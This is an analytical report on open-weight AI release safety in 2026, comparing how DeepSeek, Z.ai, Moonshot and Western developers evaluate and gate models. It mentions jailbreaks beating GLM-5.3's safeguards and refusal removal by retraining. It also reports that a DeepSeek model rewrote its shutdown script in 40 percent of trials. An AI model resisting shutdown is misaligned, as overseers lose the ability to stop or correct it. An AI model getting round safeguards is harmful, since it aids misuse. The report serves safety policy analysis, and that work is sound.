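Outside tests have focused mostly on hacking, which was the only subject of AISI's study and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted as dangerous. Unlike Meta's tests of Llama 3.1, none of these evaluations compared people working with and without the model. They therefore provide fairly good evidence of how well Chinese open models can hack, but much less evidence of how far the models could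 help someone make a biological weapon.

No developer has to act on these findings. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks reportedly leaves out open models, and neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model's weights. Their findings can still influence the next release by embarrassing a company or alerting its government. Four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai attributed the delay to the new model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws and did not cite outside findings about GLM-5.2.

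## August to December 2026: Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek set conditions for releasing weights

Z.ai put GLM-5.3 online on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. It held a safety review in between, because the model was better at hacking than the company had expected. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December DeepSeek published the conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights.

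### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Staged releases of this kind are rare. None of the ten technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined in 2025 mentioned one, although OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss that summer to run more tests. Z.ai reached the fourth level of uptake by delaying the release of its weights in response to a finding about danger. But it had no published safety framework when it released GLM-5.2 in June, so outsiders had no rule to hold it to and can't tell what result would have made it wait longer or withhold the weights permanently.

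Z.ai said it would use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. Only changes to the model itself, such as extra refusal training, carry over to downloaded copies, and attackers can undo those changes.

The published model was still easy to misuse. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Judging what the two weeks changed would require the same test on the version that went online on 14 August. If the techniques had worked every time on that version, a drop to 64 percent would be progress, but of little practical use, because an attacker who tried twice would still succeed at least once about 87 percent of the time, if the two attempts were independent.

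A delay can also give outsiders time to test the model and warn people. The British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3 in July, publishing their assessment four days before the weights came out. The delay to GLM-5.3 gave Z.ai time to work on the model, but CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights, so businesses and security teams didn't have its findings before the release.

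Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 also requires companies that offer the model to others at very large scale to undergo a security review. This is sensible because these companies can run the filters and monitoring that Z.ai can't attach to the weights, and their reputations and legal departments give them reason to comply. But the requirement doesn't cover smaller hosts. Small operators own most of the 175,000 computers that SentinelLABS found running open models on the public internet, and a criminal using a few rented machines has no reason to follow the licence.

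### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot intervened earlier, during training, by filtering the data. A developer does this by sorting documents, usually with keywords or a classifier, dropping those that teach the dangerous subject, and training the model on the rest. For hacking, the dropped documents might include working attack code and step-by-step accounts of past break-ins. An attacker who wants to restore the skill has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder than removing refusals.

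Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because so much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, spot mistakes and run its own tests may work out an attack that was not in its training data. Removing all of those skills would ruin the model for programmers, its main customers.

Moonshot compared the filtered model with an unfiltered build on its own test of exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The unfiltered build scored 90.5 percent and the filtered one 81.0 percent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. It also beat its predecessor, so anyone who switches to it gets a better hacking tool.

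Moonshot has not published the test, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Suppose the test has 200 tasks. The unfiltered build would solve 181 of them and the filtered one 162. If 160 of the tasks are easy enough for both builds to solve every time, the unfiltered build solves 21 of the 40 hard ones and the filtered build only 2, which would mean filtering removed nearly all of the model's most dangerous skill. If the 19 lost tasks are instead spread evenly over easy and hard ones, filtering has only made the model a little less reliable, and a second attempt would often make up for it. Results broken down by difficulty would show which is the case, as would running both builds on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench.

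Moonshot's two scores also don't show how well the filtered model performs after someone retrains it on hacking material, which matters most for a downloadable model. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss. If a few hours of retraining brought Kimi K3.1 Pro back to 90 percent, filtering would have slowed down only careless attackers, but if it took weeks and a large specialist dataset, filtering would have put the skill beyond most criminals. Filtering held up well in the earlier experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, but it had no visible effect on gpt-oss's knowledge of biology.

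Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of releasing weights, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### DeepSeek publishes a policy, and it disappears

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", a term that the EU's AI Act also uses. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first on frontier risks written specifically for open-weight release. The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is older, but neither organisation was deciding whether to release a leading model of its own.

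By the next day, the document was gone from DeepSeek's website. Guancha published screenshots of the site's transparency page from both days and based its report on a copy that users had saved. Guancha gave no reason for the removal, and DeepSeek may only be correcting the text. The removal still matters because a published policy is useful mainly for holding a company to its commitments, and DeepSeek could now argue that the saved version was never final.

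DeepSeek opens the document by restating that it will keep releasing weights. It argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and let users keep control of their data and depend less on any single provider. It presents the policy as a way to manage the risks of open release while keeping these benefits. Guancha reports that some developers nevertheless took the policy as a sign that DeepSeek would stop releasing weights.

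### Four risks and three questions

The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, where a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or sways someone who makes important decisions.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

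According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the behaviours that DeepSeek counts as loss of control include a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and building other AI systems. DeepSeek's policy therefore covers dangers that are not named in China's standard for public AI services, which DeepSeek helped draft.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek separates the first two questions because being able to deceive people is different from tending to do so.

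A good answer to the second question is reassuring for a chatbot on DeepSeek's own servers. It is less reassuring for a downloadable model, because users can retrain the model to remove its inclinations as well as its refusals. A cautious evaluator would therefore rely mostly on the first question when deciding whether to publish weights.

### Separate approval for the service and the weights

Under the policy, DeepSeek separately assesses whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to release its weights for download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that each kind of release needs its own approval, so a model approved for the website and API may still fail the test for download. This is a standing rule, whereas Z.ai treated the two differently for one model, for two weeks.

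To decide how strictly to treat a model, DeepSeek compares it with two groups of reference models. One consists of the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other of leading closed models that people can reach only through a controlled service. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels in each risk area. If *s* is the new model's score, *o* the score of the strongest open model and *f* that of the frontier reference, the rule is:

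L1 if s < o

L2 if o ≤ s < f

L3 if s ≥ f

Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives a detailed account of what follows from each level.

| Level | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | Complete its ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Carry out a red-line analysis; apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release; test the model without service-level safeguards; consider a staged release; get its ethics committee's explicit approval |
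| L3 | Show through a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line, with a safety margin that it records internally; otherwise it may not publish the weights |

DeepSeek only has to "consider" a staged release at L2, so it could reject one after brief thought. The preference for safeguards that still work after release is more substantial, because it favours measures like Moonshot's data filtering over server-side filters, which an open developer might otherwise count as safeguards.

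If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead. It can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). These measures all apply to a model that already exists, whereas closed developers had recently delayed training itself. Liu reports that OpenAI had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

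### One model at three levels

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area, where a higher score means more danger. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Frontier reference | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 77 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 48 | L1 |
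| Loss of control | 40 | 62 | 35 | L1 |

Because of the model's hacking score, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its red-line analysis shows a safety margin for cyberattacks, even if the model looks harmless in other areas. It also has to meet the L2 conditions for chemical and biological risks. Meanwhile, it could offer the model through its own service if it judged that its filters and monitoring were enough there.

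DeepSeek sensibly does not use a model's overall ranking to set the level. In the example, the new model averages 54.5 across the four areas, compared with 51.25 for the open reference and 68 for the frontier reference. Those averages alone would make it an ordinary L2 case and hide the fact that it can hack better than the closed frontier model.

Real scores will be less clear-cut than these, because each area has many tests and a model can beat the reference on one and lose on another, as gpt-oss did against Kimi K2. The choice of tests could then determine whether a model is rated L1 or L2. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so its staff would decide such cases.

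The frontier reference is also hard to measure, because DeepSeek has to test its competitors' closed models from outside, with their safeguards on. The British and American institutes could test American models with the server-side safeguards off, but the developers are unlikely to give DeepSeek the same access. If DeepSeek counts refusals as failures, it will underestimate its competitors' models and put more of its own at L3 than it should. This error would at least make the policy stricter. DeepSeek could avoid it by using others' published scores where they exist.

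### Testing without the filter

Before releasing any model openly, DeepSeek tests it in the four areas with server-side safeguards switched off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Guancha and Liu report the same. Cheng lists the test among the conditions for L2. DeepSeek probably requires it for every open release and repeats the requirement for L2, though Cheng's list might suggest that L1 models are exempt.

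DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 showed how much difference the filter makes, but it came out eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would have to know the results without the filter before the release.

Concordia AI found a similar difference in November 2026, when it tested a more recent model, V4-Pro-0813, in an independent assessment commissioned by DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40 percent of trials without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment that could have turned out badly, and Concordia AI published it, which is a clear advance on the anonymous ratings that Chinese developers were used to. However, Concordia AI is not a complete outsider, since it co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek takes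 its red lines.

The model's trained refusals remain when the filter is switched off. A test in this state shows what an ordinary user would get from the downloaded file, but an attacker would remove the refusals first. Refusals hid much of gpt-oss's ability in biology until OpenAI removed them, and DeepSeek would miss a similar danger if it only switched off its filter and counted the harmful answers. Its evaluators could catch the danger when they answer the first of their three questions, what the model is able to do, but they would have to remove the refusals or retrain the model to answer it properly.

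### Who decides, and what the public learns

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. The members come from its management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or above. It also oversees the policy, reviews major changes to it and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. It can invite outside experts.

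All the committee's voting members therefore work for DeepSeek, and some work on the product whose release they would be delaying. DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict of interest by keeping the teams that run safety evaluations independent of those that manage releases. This protects the test results better than the release decision, because the committee that receives the results includes people from both groups.

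After a release, DeepSeek will watch public reports and research on its models and accept complaints through a published contact. If its safety measurements get worse, it will look for the cause and adjust its training data or methods. This can fix the problem in its own service but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

The most useful clause for outsiders is DeepSeek's promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. Besides technical details, intended uses and known limitations, the card must include a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy. According to Cheng, the statement must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluations, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. DeepSeek released R1 without any such statement. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, people will be able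 to read its safety results when deciding whether to install a model.

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. A card could therefore report that the committee found an adequate margin without revealing how large it was.

Cheng reports that DeepSeek counts its licence and acceptable-use terms among its safeguards for open weights, and that they cover the harms in the policy. This is also puzzling, because DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence. Any prohibition would have to be in a separate document that the licence contradicts, as with Alibaba's Qwen models.

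### How the limit moves

The L1 limit is the score of the best open model at the time, whoever made it. The invented model scored 58 for chemical and biological risks and 77 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek leaves it unreleased for three months. In that time, another company publishes an open model that scores 61 for chemical and biological risks, and an American company launches a closed model that scores 85 for cyberattacks.

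| Risk area | New model | Level in December | What changed | Level in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risks | 58 | L2 | Strongest open model rises from 50 to 61 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 77 | L3 | Frontier reference rises from 75 to 85 | L2 |

DeepSeek has not changed the model, which would help a would-be poisoner as much in March as in December. But DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis in the first area, and in the second it no longer has to show a safety margin to avoid the ban that applies at L3. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, waiting a few months could move many models down a level.

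The limit for hacking is already high. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If no stronger one has appeared since, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker model at L1, even if that model could also build complete working attacks by itself. Z.ai would then have unintentionally determined how closely DeepSeek examines its next model by publishing GLM-5.3 after two weeks.

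Conversely, a developer that holds its own model back can keep the limit lower for others. Suppose DeepSeek used Moonshot's exploit test, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open model, and DeepSeek's new model scored 85 percent. If Moonshot released the filtered model, which scored 81.0 percent, DeepSeek's model would be at L2 and the committee would have to approve it. If Moonshot released the unfiltered build, which scored 90.5 percent, DeepSeek's model would be at L1.

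DeepSeek's rule is nevertheless better than the simplest marginal-risk argument, under which each release may go slightly beyond the best open model. A model at L1 is weaker than something people can already download, so releasing it cannot raise the maximum capability of open models. If every open developer followed DeepSeek's policy, only a model at L2 or L3 could raise that maximum, and someone would have to carry out a red-line analysis before its release. The maximum could then rise without such an analysis only when a developer without a similar rule published a stronger model.

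Even then, DeepSeek could make the usual marginal-risk argument that withholding the weaker of two models achieves little. That argument is less convincing when the new model is much cheaper or easier to run than the reference model. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was worse at hacking than GLM-5.2, but an attacker could make about 39 attempts at the simulated network attack with V4-Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2. Comparing scores alone would put V4-Pro at L1 without accounting for this difference in price.

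### Do the red lines set a ceiling?

Red lines are supposed to stop the comparison from drifting upwards indefinitely. A red line marks a risk that is unacceptable whatever other models can do, so it should not move when a competitor publishes a stronger model. For a model at L2 or L3, DeepSeek has to check how far the remaining risk is from the line. At L3, it must also find a safety margin before it can publish the weights.

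A model at L1 gets no red-line analysis, even if it is over the red line. Suppose the red line for chemical and biological risks corresponds to a score of 70, and another company publishes an open model that scores 75. If DeepSeek then finishes a model that scores 72, that model is over the red line but below the strongest open model, so it is at L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. The red line therefore doesn't limit DeepSeek when another company has already released a stronger model above it, which is when the limit is most needed.

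Two other parts of the policy could still stop this model. DeepSeek promises not to proceed with a release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, and this seems to apply at every level. Cheng lists five things that DeepSeek must also record when it estimates a risk: severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution. Marginal contribution is what this one release adds, while cumulative contribution should cover the total from a series of releases, which a comparison with the latest model leaves out. An evaluator who took the cumulative contribution seriously might reject the model that scored 72, but the policy requires only a record of it and sets no limit.

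DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that there are five across the four risk areas, based on the same three considerations as in the first version: the setting, the source of harm and the model's enabling abilities. For example, an assessor might consider an unmonitored copy on a private computer, a small group with some training in biology, and a model that can explain why the group's laboratory work keeps failing. This describes a danger well, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether a particular model has reached the red line.

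A numerical threshold, like the one Meta set for its first hacking exercises, would make the line easier to check. DeepSeek's use of expert judgement has some advantages, because tests go out of date quickly and a company can train a model to stay just under a known score. But outsiders have to trust experts who work for DeepSeek and record the margin in a document that the company does not promise to publish. Cheng considers the measurement of this margin one of the policy's real tests, along with whether DeepSeek keeps testing its models without filters. Guancha asks what the company will choose when safety and commercial interests conflict.

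## December 2026: how Western and Chinese open developers compare, and what moved them

While DeepSeek's policy was online, five of eleven well-known open developers had a public safety framework. The other four are American. Z.ai and Moonshot had no public framework, but both changed what they released in 2026 because of a model's hacking ability.

### Eleven developers and four practices

The numbers in the table are levels of uptake: a practice at level 1 has been promised, at level 2 published, at level 3 carried out with results shown, and at level 4 is able to change a release. The table omits the fifth level, outside checks, because anyone can test a downloadable model, whatever its developer does. "None known" means only that there is no public evidence.

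| Developer | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests | Model report | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (open models) | 4: delayed gpt-oss for more tests | 4: included a version trained to be harmful | 3: came out with gpt-oss | 2: gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Google (open models) | 2: effect on Gemma unclear | 3: no known results for a retrained version | 3: brief on data filtering | 2: ShieldGemma |
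| Meta | 4: applied thresholds to Muse Spark Open | 4: results counted towards that release | 3: card at release, full evaluation to follow | 2: Llama Guard |
| NVIDIA | 2: no capability thresholds | None known | 2: a paragraph on data filtering | 2: Nemotron series |
| Mistral | 1: Seoul commitments | None known | None known on severe risks | 2: Shieldstral |
| Allen Institute for AI (nonprofit) | None known | None known | 2: technical reports | 2: WildGuard |
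| DeepSeek | 2: offline after a day | 3: commissioned an outside assessment | 3: eight months late for R1 | 2: the design of its own filter |
| Alibaba | None known | 1: said it would reduce hacking ability | 2: few safety details | 3: Qwen3Guard, also used in training |
| Z.ai | 1: Seoul commitments | 4: a finding delayed GLM-5.3 | None known for GLM-5.2 | None known |
| Moonshot | None known | 4: filtered hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3: two scores on its own test | None known |
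| MiniMax | 1: Seoul commitments | None known | None known | None known |

Alibaba and MiniMax released new models in early December 2026. Neither is known to have published a framework specifying which test results would have ruled out releasing them.

Four of the six Western developers have published frameworks, compared with one of the five Chinese developers. All six Western developers have also released a classifier. But in the second half of 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot reached the fourth level on tests without first reaching the second level on frameworks. Judged only on policies, both would rank below NVIDIA, which has a framework but isn't known to have tested an open model for dangerous capabilities.

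Nationality does not fully explain the difference, since Mistral's record on safety frameworks is no better than MiniMax's. Having a closed business also seems to matter, since OpenAI and Google could extend the work they already did for their closed models to their open ones. Meta fits this explanation less well, because it published its framework in February 2025, when it still released its leading models openly.

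### What the AI Safety Index rewards

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to compare these companies on one scale. The institute collects public documents and survey answers, and independent experts use them to grade each company from A to F in six domains. The experts grade against an absolute standard, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averages their grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

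Eight reviewers used 35 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, and seven used 37 for its summer 2026 edition, which came out in July.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
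| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | |

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI dropped a letter grade because its score fell by 0.03 points. Two reviewers left the panel between the editions and one joined. On a panel of seven, one reviewer who grades a company a full letter lower in every domain reduces its score by about 0.14. Alibaba's score fell by less than that. DeepSeek's fell by as much as about four such reviewers would cause, so its fall probably reflects a broad change of opinion.

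DeepSeek may have fallen partly because its evidence went out of date. The index assesses what companies do for their current flagship models, and DeepSeek's long safety report covered R1, which V4 had replaced by the summer. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's grades for risk assessment dropped from D to F, and Z.ai's dropped from D+ to F. Any of the three could have lost those marks without cutting back its testing, if it released a stronger model and didn't publish new results.

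The index rewards disclosure heavily. Ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information, and four more are about safety frameworks. The ten include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Meta answered the survey for the summer edition but not the previous one, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered for the previous edition but not the summer one, and fell from fourth to seventh. Other things changed at both companies, including Meta's framework, so the survey can't explain all of the change in their rankings. Z.ai answered both times and still did worse in the summer edition.

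The "current harms" domain comes closer to measuring conduct because it uses benchmarks of how models behave and companies' records on incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this domain, one step below Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while Meta and DeepSeek each got a D-. Z.ai and Alibaba would rank well ahead of Meta on this domain alone.

The grades for frameworks are harder to defend. The summer edition states that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published framework, which settles the institute's earlier disagreement with METR about Z.ai. It also states, in the same words for each company, that the rating mostly reflects Chinese regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- and DeepSeek got an F. In December the reviewers had praised some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents, but these rules apply to all three companies.

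The institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June 2026, so that edition does not cover Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, Moonshot's filtering, Muse Spark Open or DeepSeek's policy. The next edition will show how the reviewers treat a company like Moonshot, which changed a model but has no framework to grade.

### What came before each change

The dates of these changes rule out some of the possible reasons for them.

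| Change | What had happened shortly before | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta publishes a framework, February 2025 | The Seoul deadline was a week away | The pledge |
| OpenAI delays gpt-oss, July 2025 | OpenAI had updated its framework in April | Its own rule |
| DeepSeek publishes safety tests of R1, September 2025 | Journal reviewers had commented on the paper | The reviewers |
| Meta widens the scope of its framework, April 2026 | California's SB 53 had taken effect in January | The law, in part |
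| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights, August 2026 | Its own tests, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, and reported talks with the commerce ministry | Its own tests, by its own account |
| Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, 2026 | British and American tests of Kimi K3 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek publishes a release policy, December 2026 | EU enforcement, China's draft export controls and an outside assessment | Unclear |

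Pledges have been a poor guide to who publishes a framework. Meta met the Seoul deadline, but Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax signed the same commitments and are not known to have published a framework. DeepSeek wrote one without signing. Deadlines seem to help mainly companies that already intend to act.

**Laws** have had more effect on frameworks in the United States. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta's second version covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's law. Meta could have picked any number, so the match strongly suggests that its lawyers had the law in mind. The evidence that European law had an effect is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates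 version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025. The EU published its code that month, but Meta refused to sign it.

Mistral, the obvious counterexample, is based in the EU, has signed the code and came last in the index. The reviewers' evidence predates 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine companies, so Mistral's grade shows only that the duties did little before anyone could enforce them. If Mistral's models are below the EU's compute threshold, the code's safety chapter may not apply to it.

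Borrowing from earlier work best explains the classifiers that NVIDIA and Alibaba released. NVIDIA built one directly on a Meta model, and Alibaba named the earlier tools it wanted to improve on. No law or pledge required either company to release a classifier.

**Outside tests** have clearly changed what a company published at least once, when Nature's reviewers got DeepSeek to report on R1's safety. Their effect on releases is harder to show. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI's report on its previous model, but in the same weeks the commerce ministry was reportedly discussing limits on advanced models with Z.ai and Alibaba. Alibaba has since said it will reduce its models' hacking ability. Companies' own explanations may not show why they acted, because a company with several reasons to be careful can truthfully mention only the one that makes it look most responsible.

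There is still a good case for believing Z.ai. CAISI and Anthropic both later found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, and a company acting mainly to please officials would probably have announced a more visible measure than a two-week delay.

### DeepSeek's wording and the EU's

DeepSeek's policy is the most interesting case because its text can be compared with possible sources. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that deals with severe risks, had been public for more than sixteen months when DeepSeek published its policy. The two documents share far more than the general structure common to most frameworks.

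| Point | EU code, July 2025 | DeepSeek, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Loss of control, defined | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The same, with the three verbs in the same order |
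| Where loss of control may come from | Misalignment, then self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI | The last seven, in the same order |
| What else matters besides ability | Inclinations, access to tools and resources, setting | The same |
| Threats to the company's own copy | Unauthorised release, unauthorised access, theft | The same three, in the same order |
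| What the public sees | A summarised version of the framework | A "policy summary" |

Zhao gives DeepSeek's definition of loss of control almost in full, so it can be compared with the EU code's. Seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so two authors are unlikely to arrive at the same order by chance. The probability is higher than 1 in 5,040, because anyone would tend to put self-replication next to self-improvement, but other matches add to the evidence. DeepSeek's account of weapons follows the EU's six stages, from design to use. Its description of manipulation covers the same two targets as the EU text, large numbers of people and important decision-makers. According to Liu, DeepSeek also warns that AI lowers the barrier to entry for malicious actors, another phrase from the code.

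ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) says that DeepSeek's policy concerns risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities".

The overlap is good evidence that somebody copied from the EU's code, but it may not have been DeepSeek. DeepSeek could have picked up the EU's wording from version 2.0 of Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which is the source of DeepSeek's red lines. The framework's first version treated self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research as separate areas, whereas the EU and DeepSeek put all three under loss of control. Comparing version 2.0 line by line with both texts would show whether DeepSeek's wording came directly from the code or through the framework.

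The policy would trace back to closed developers' practices in either case, because their frameworks predate the EU code and the code's drafters revised it using comments from AI companies, among others. DeepSeek seems to have adopted a version of those practices that regulators had already written into general rules.

### Reference models and safety margins

Where DeepSeek departs from the code, it usually makes things easier for itself.

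Both texts let a developer compare a new model with an existing one. Under the code, the existing model must be a "safe reference model". Either it was on the market before the code came out, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The company making the comparison must also know the reference model well, which normally means having its weights and other technical details, and must have no other good reason to think it unsafe. Apart from minor differences, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the specific danger.

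DeepSeek compares its model with the strongest open one, whether or not that model is safe. Suppose it finishes a model slightly weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's policy would place the new model at L1, the lowest level for cyberattacks, and require only an ordinary assessment. GLM-5.3 would probably not qualify as a reference under the code, because it came out a year after the code, Z.ai hasn't signed, and Anthropic found that the model could build working attacks without human help. The new model would therefore need a full assessment under the code.

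If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the code gives the developer six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. DeepSeek's reference changes whenever somebody publishes a stronger model, but press accounts of the policy describe no similar requirement for when the reference turns out to be unsafe.

The code has its own loophole. Any model on the market before the code came out can be a safe reference, even if nobody assessed it, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The original R1 meets the date condition, and a developer with a weak model could cite it to avoid much of the work.

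The two texts use safety margins differently too:

- **When it applies.** The code requires a margin for every severe risk that a developer identifies. DeepSeek makes one a condition of publishing weights only at its highest level, L3.
- **What it has to allow for.** Under the code, the margin must cover improvements after the assessment, tests that missed part of a model's ability, and safeguards that users get around. Cheng considers how to quantify the margin an open problem for DeepSeek's policy.
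- **Who sees it.** Signatories describe their margins in a report to the AI Office. DeepSeek keeps an internal record.

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* warns that organisations under EU rules may have to test DeepSeek's models themselves, partly because the company doesn't promise to publish these analyses.

The code also requires measurable risk tiers, while DeepSeek has nothing above L3 except its red lines, which rely on expert judgement. DeepSeek tests its models with server-side filters off, but the code calls for tests of how well safeguards withstand attackers who retrain the model. DeepSeek would have to rewrite these parts of its policy before it could credibly claim to follow the code.

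The code's examples of safeguards include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially", and DeepSeek similarly has to consider a staged release at L2. But DeepSeek could have taken the idea from its competitor Z.ai, which had staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August.

### Do EU duties apply to DeepSeek?

The basic duties apply to DeepSeek if it offers its models in the EU. The safety duties depend mostly on training compute, and DeepSeek-V3 was below the threshold of 10^25 operations. A successor that used as many parameters per token as V3 would cross the threshold after about 45 trillion tokens of training, roughly three times V3's total. DeepSeek could easily reach that total, since it trains larger models each year.

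The Commission doesn't have to wait for that. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown how a company could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. There is no public sign that the office has designated a DeepSeek model.

The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter had assumed that the safety duties would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They worried that hundreds of models could soon pass the compute threshold, so they urged the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the most advanced models. If it does, a DeepSeek model some months behind the leaders might be exempt even if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

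DeepSeek could still have had the EU in mind, because enforcement began in August 2026. A company that hasn't signed the code has to demonstrate its compliance another way, and a policy that uses the code's vocabulary would be a convenient start. Under the code, developers should also finalize their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the EU market. If DeepSeek releases a much larger model in late December or January, this explanation will be more plausible.

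Even a fully compliant policy would leave DeepSeek a lot of freedom. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The AI Office can ask for their results, but nothing requires companies to disclose that these were their own choices. DeepSeek makes this kind of choice when it uses expert judgement to place a model at L1 or L2.

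### Other explanations for DeepSeek's policy

**The Chinese framework** is the only one of these sources that DeepSeek reportedly cites, so it certainly influenced DeepSeek's red lines. The citation doesn't show why DeepSeek acted in December 2026, more than a year after the framework's first version came out. A Chinese company may also have found it easier to credit a Chinese text than a European one.

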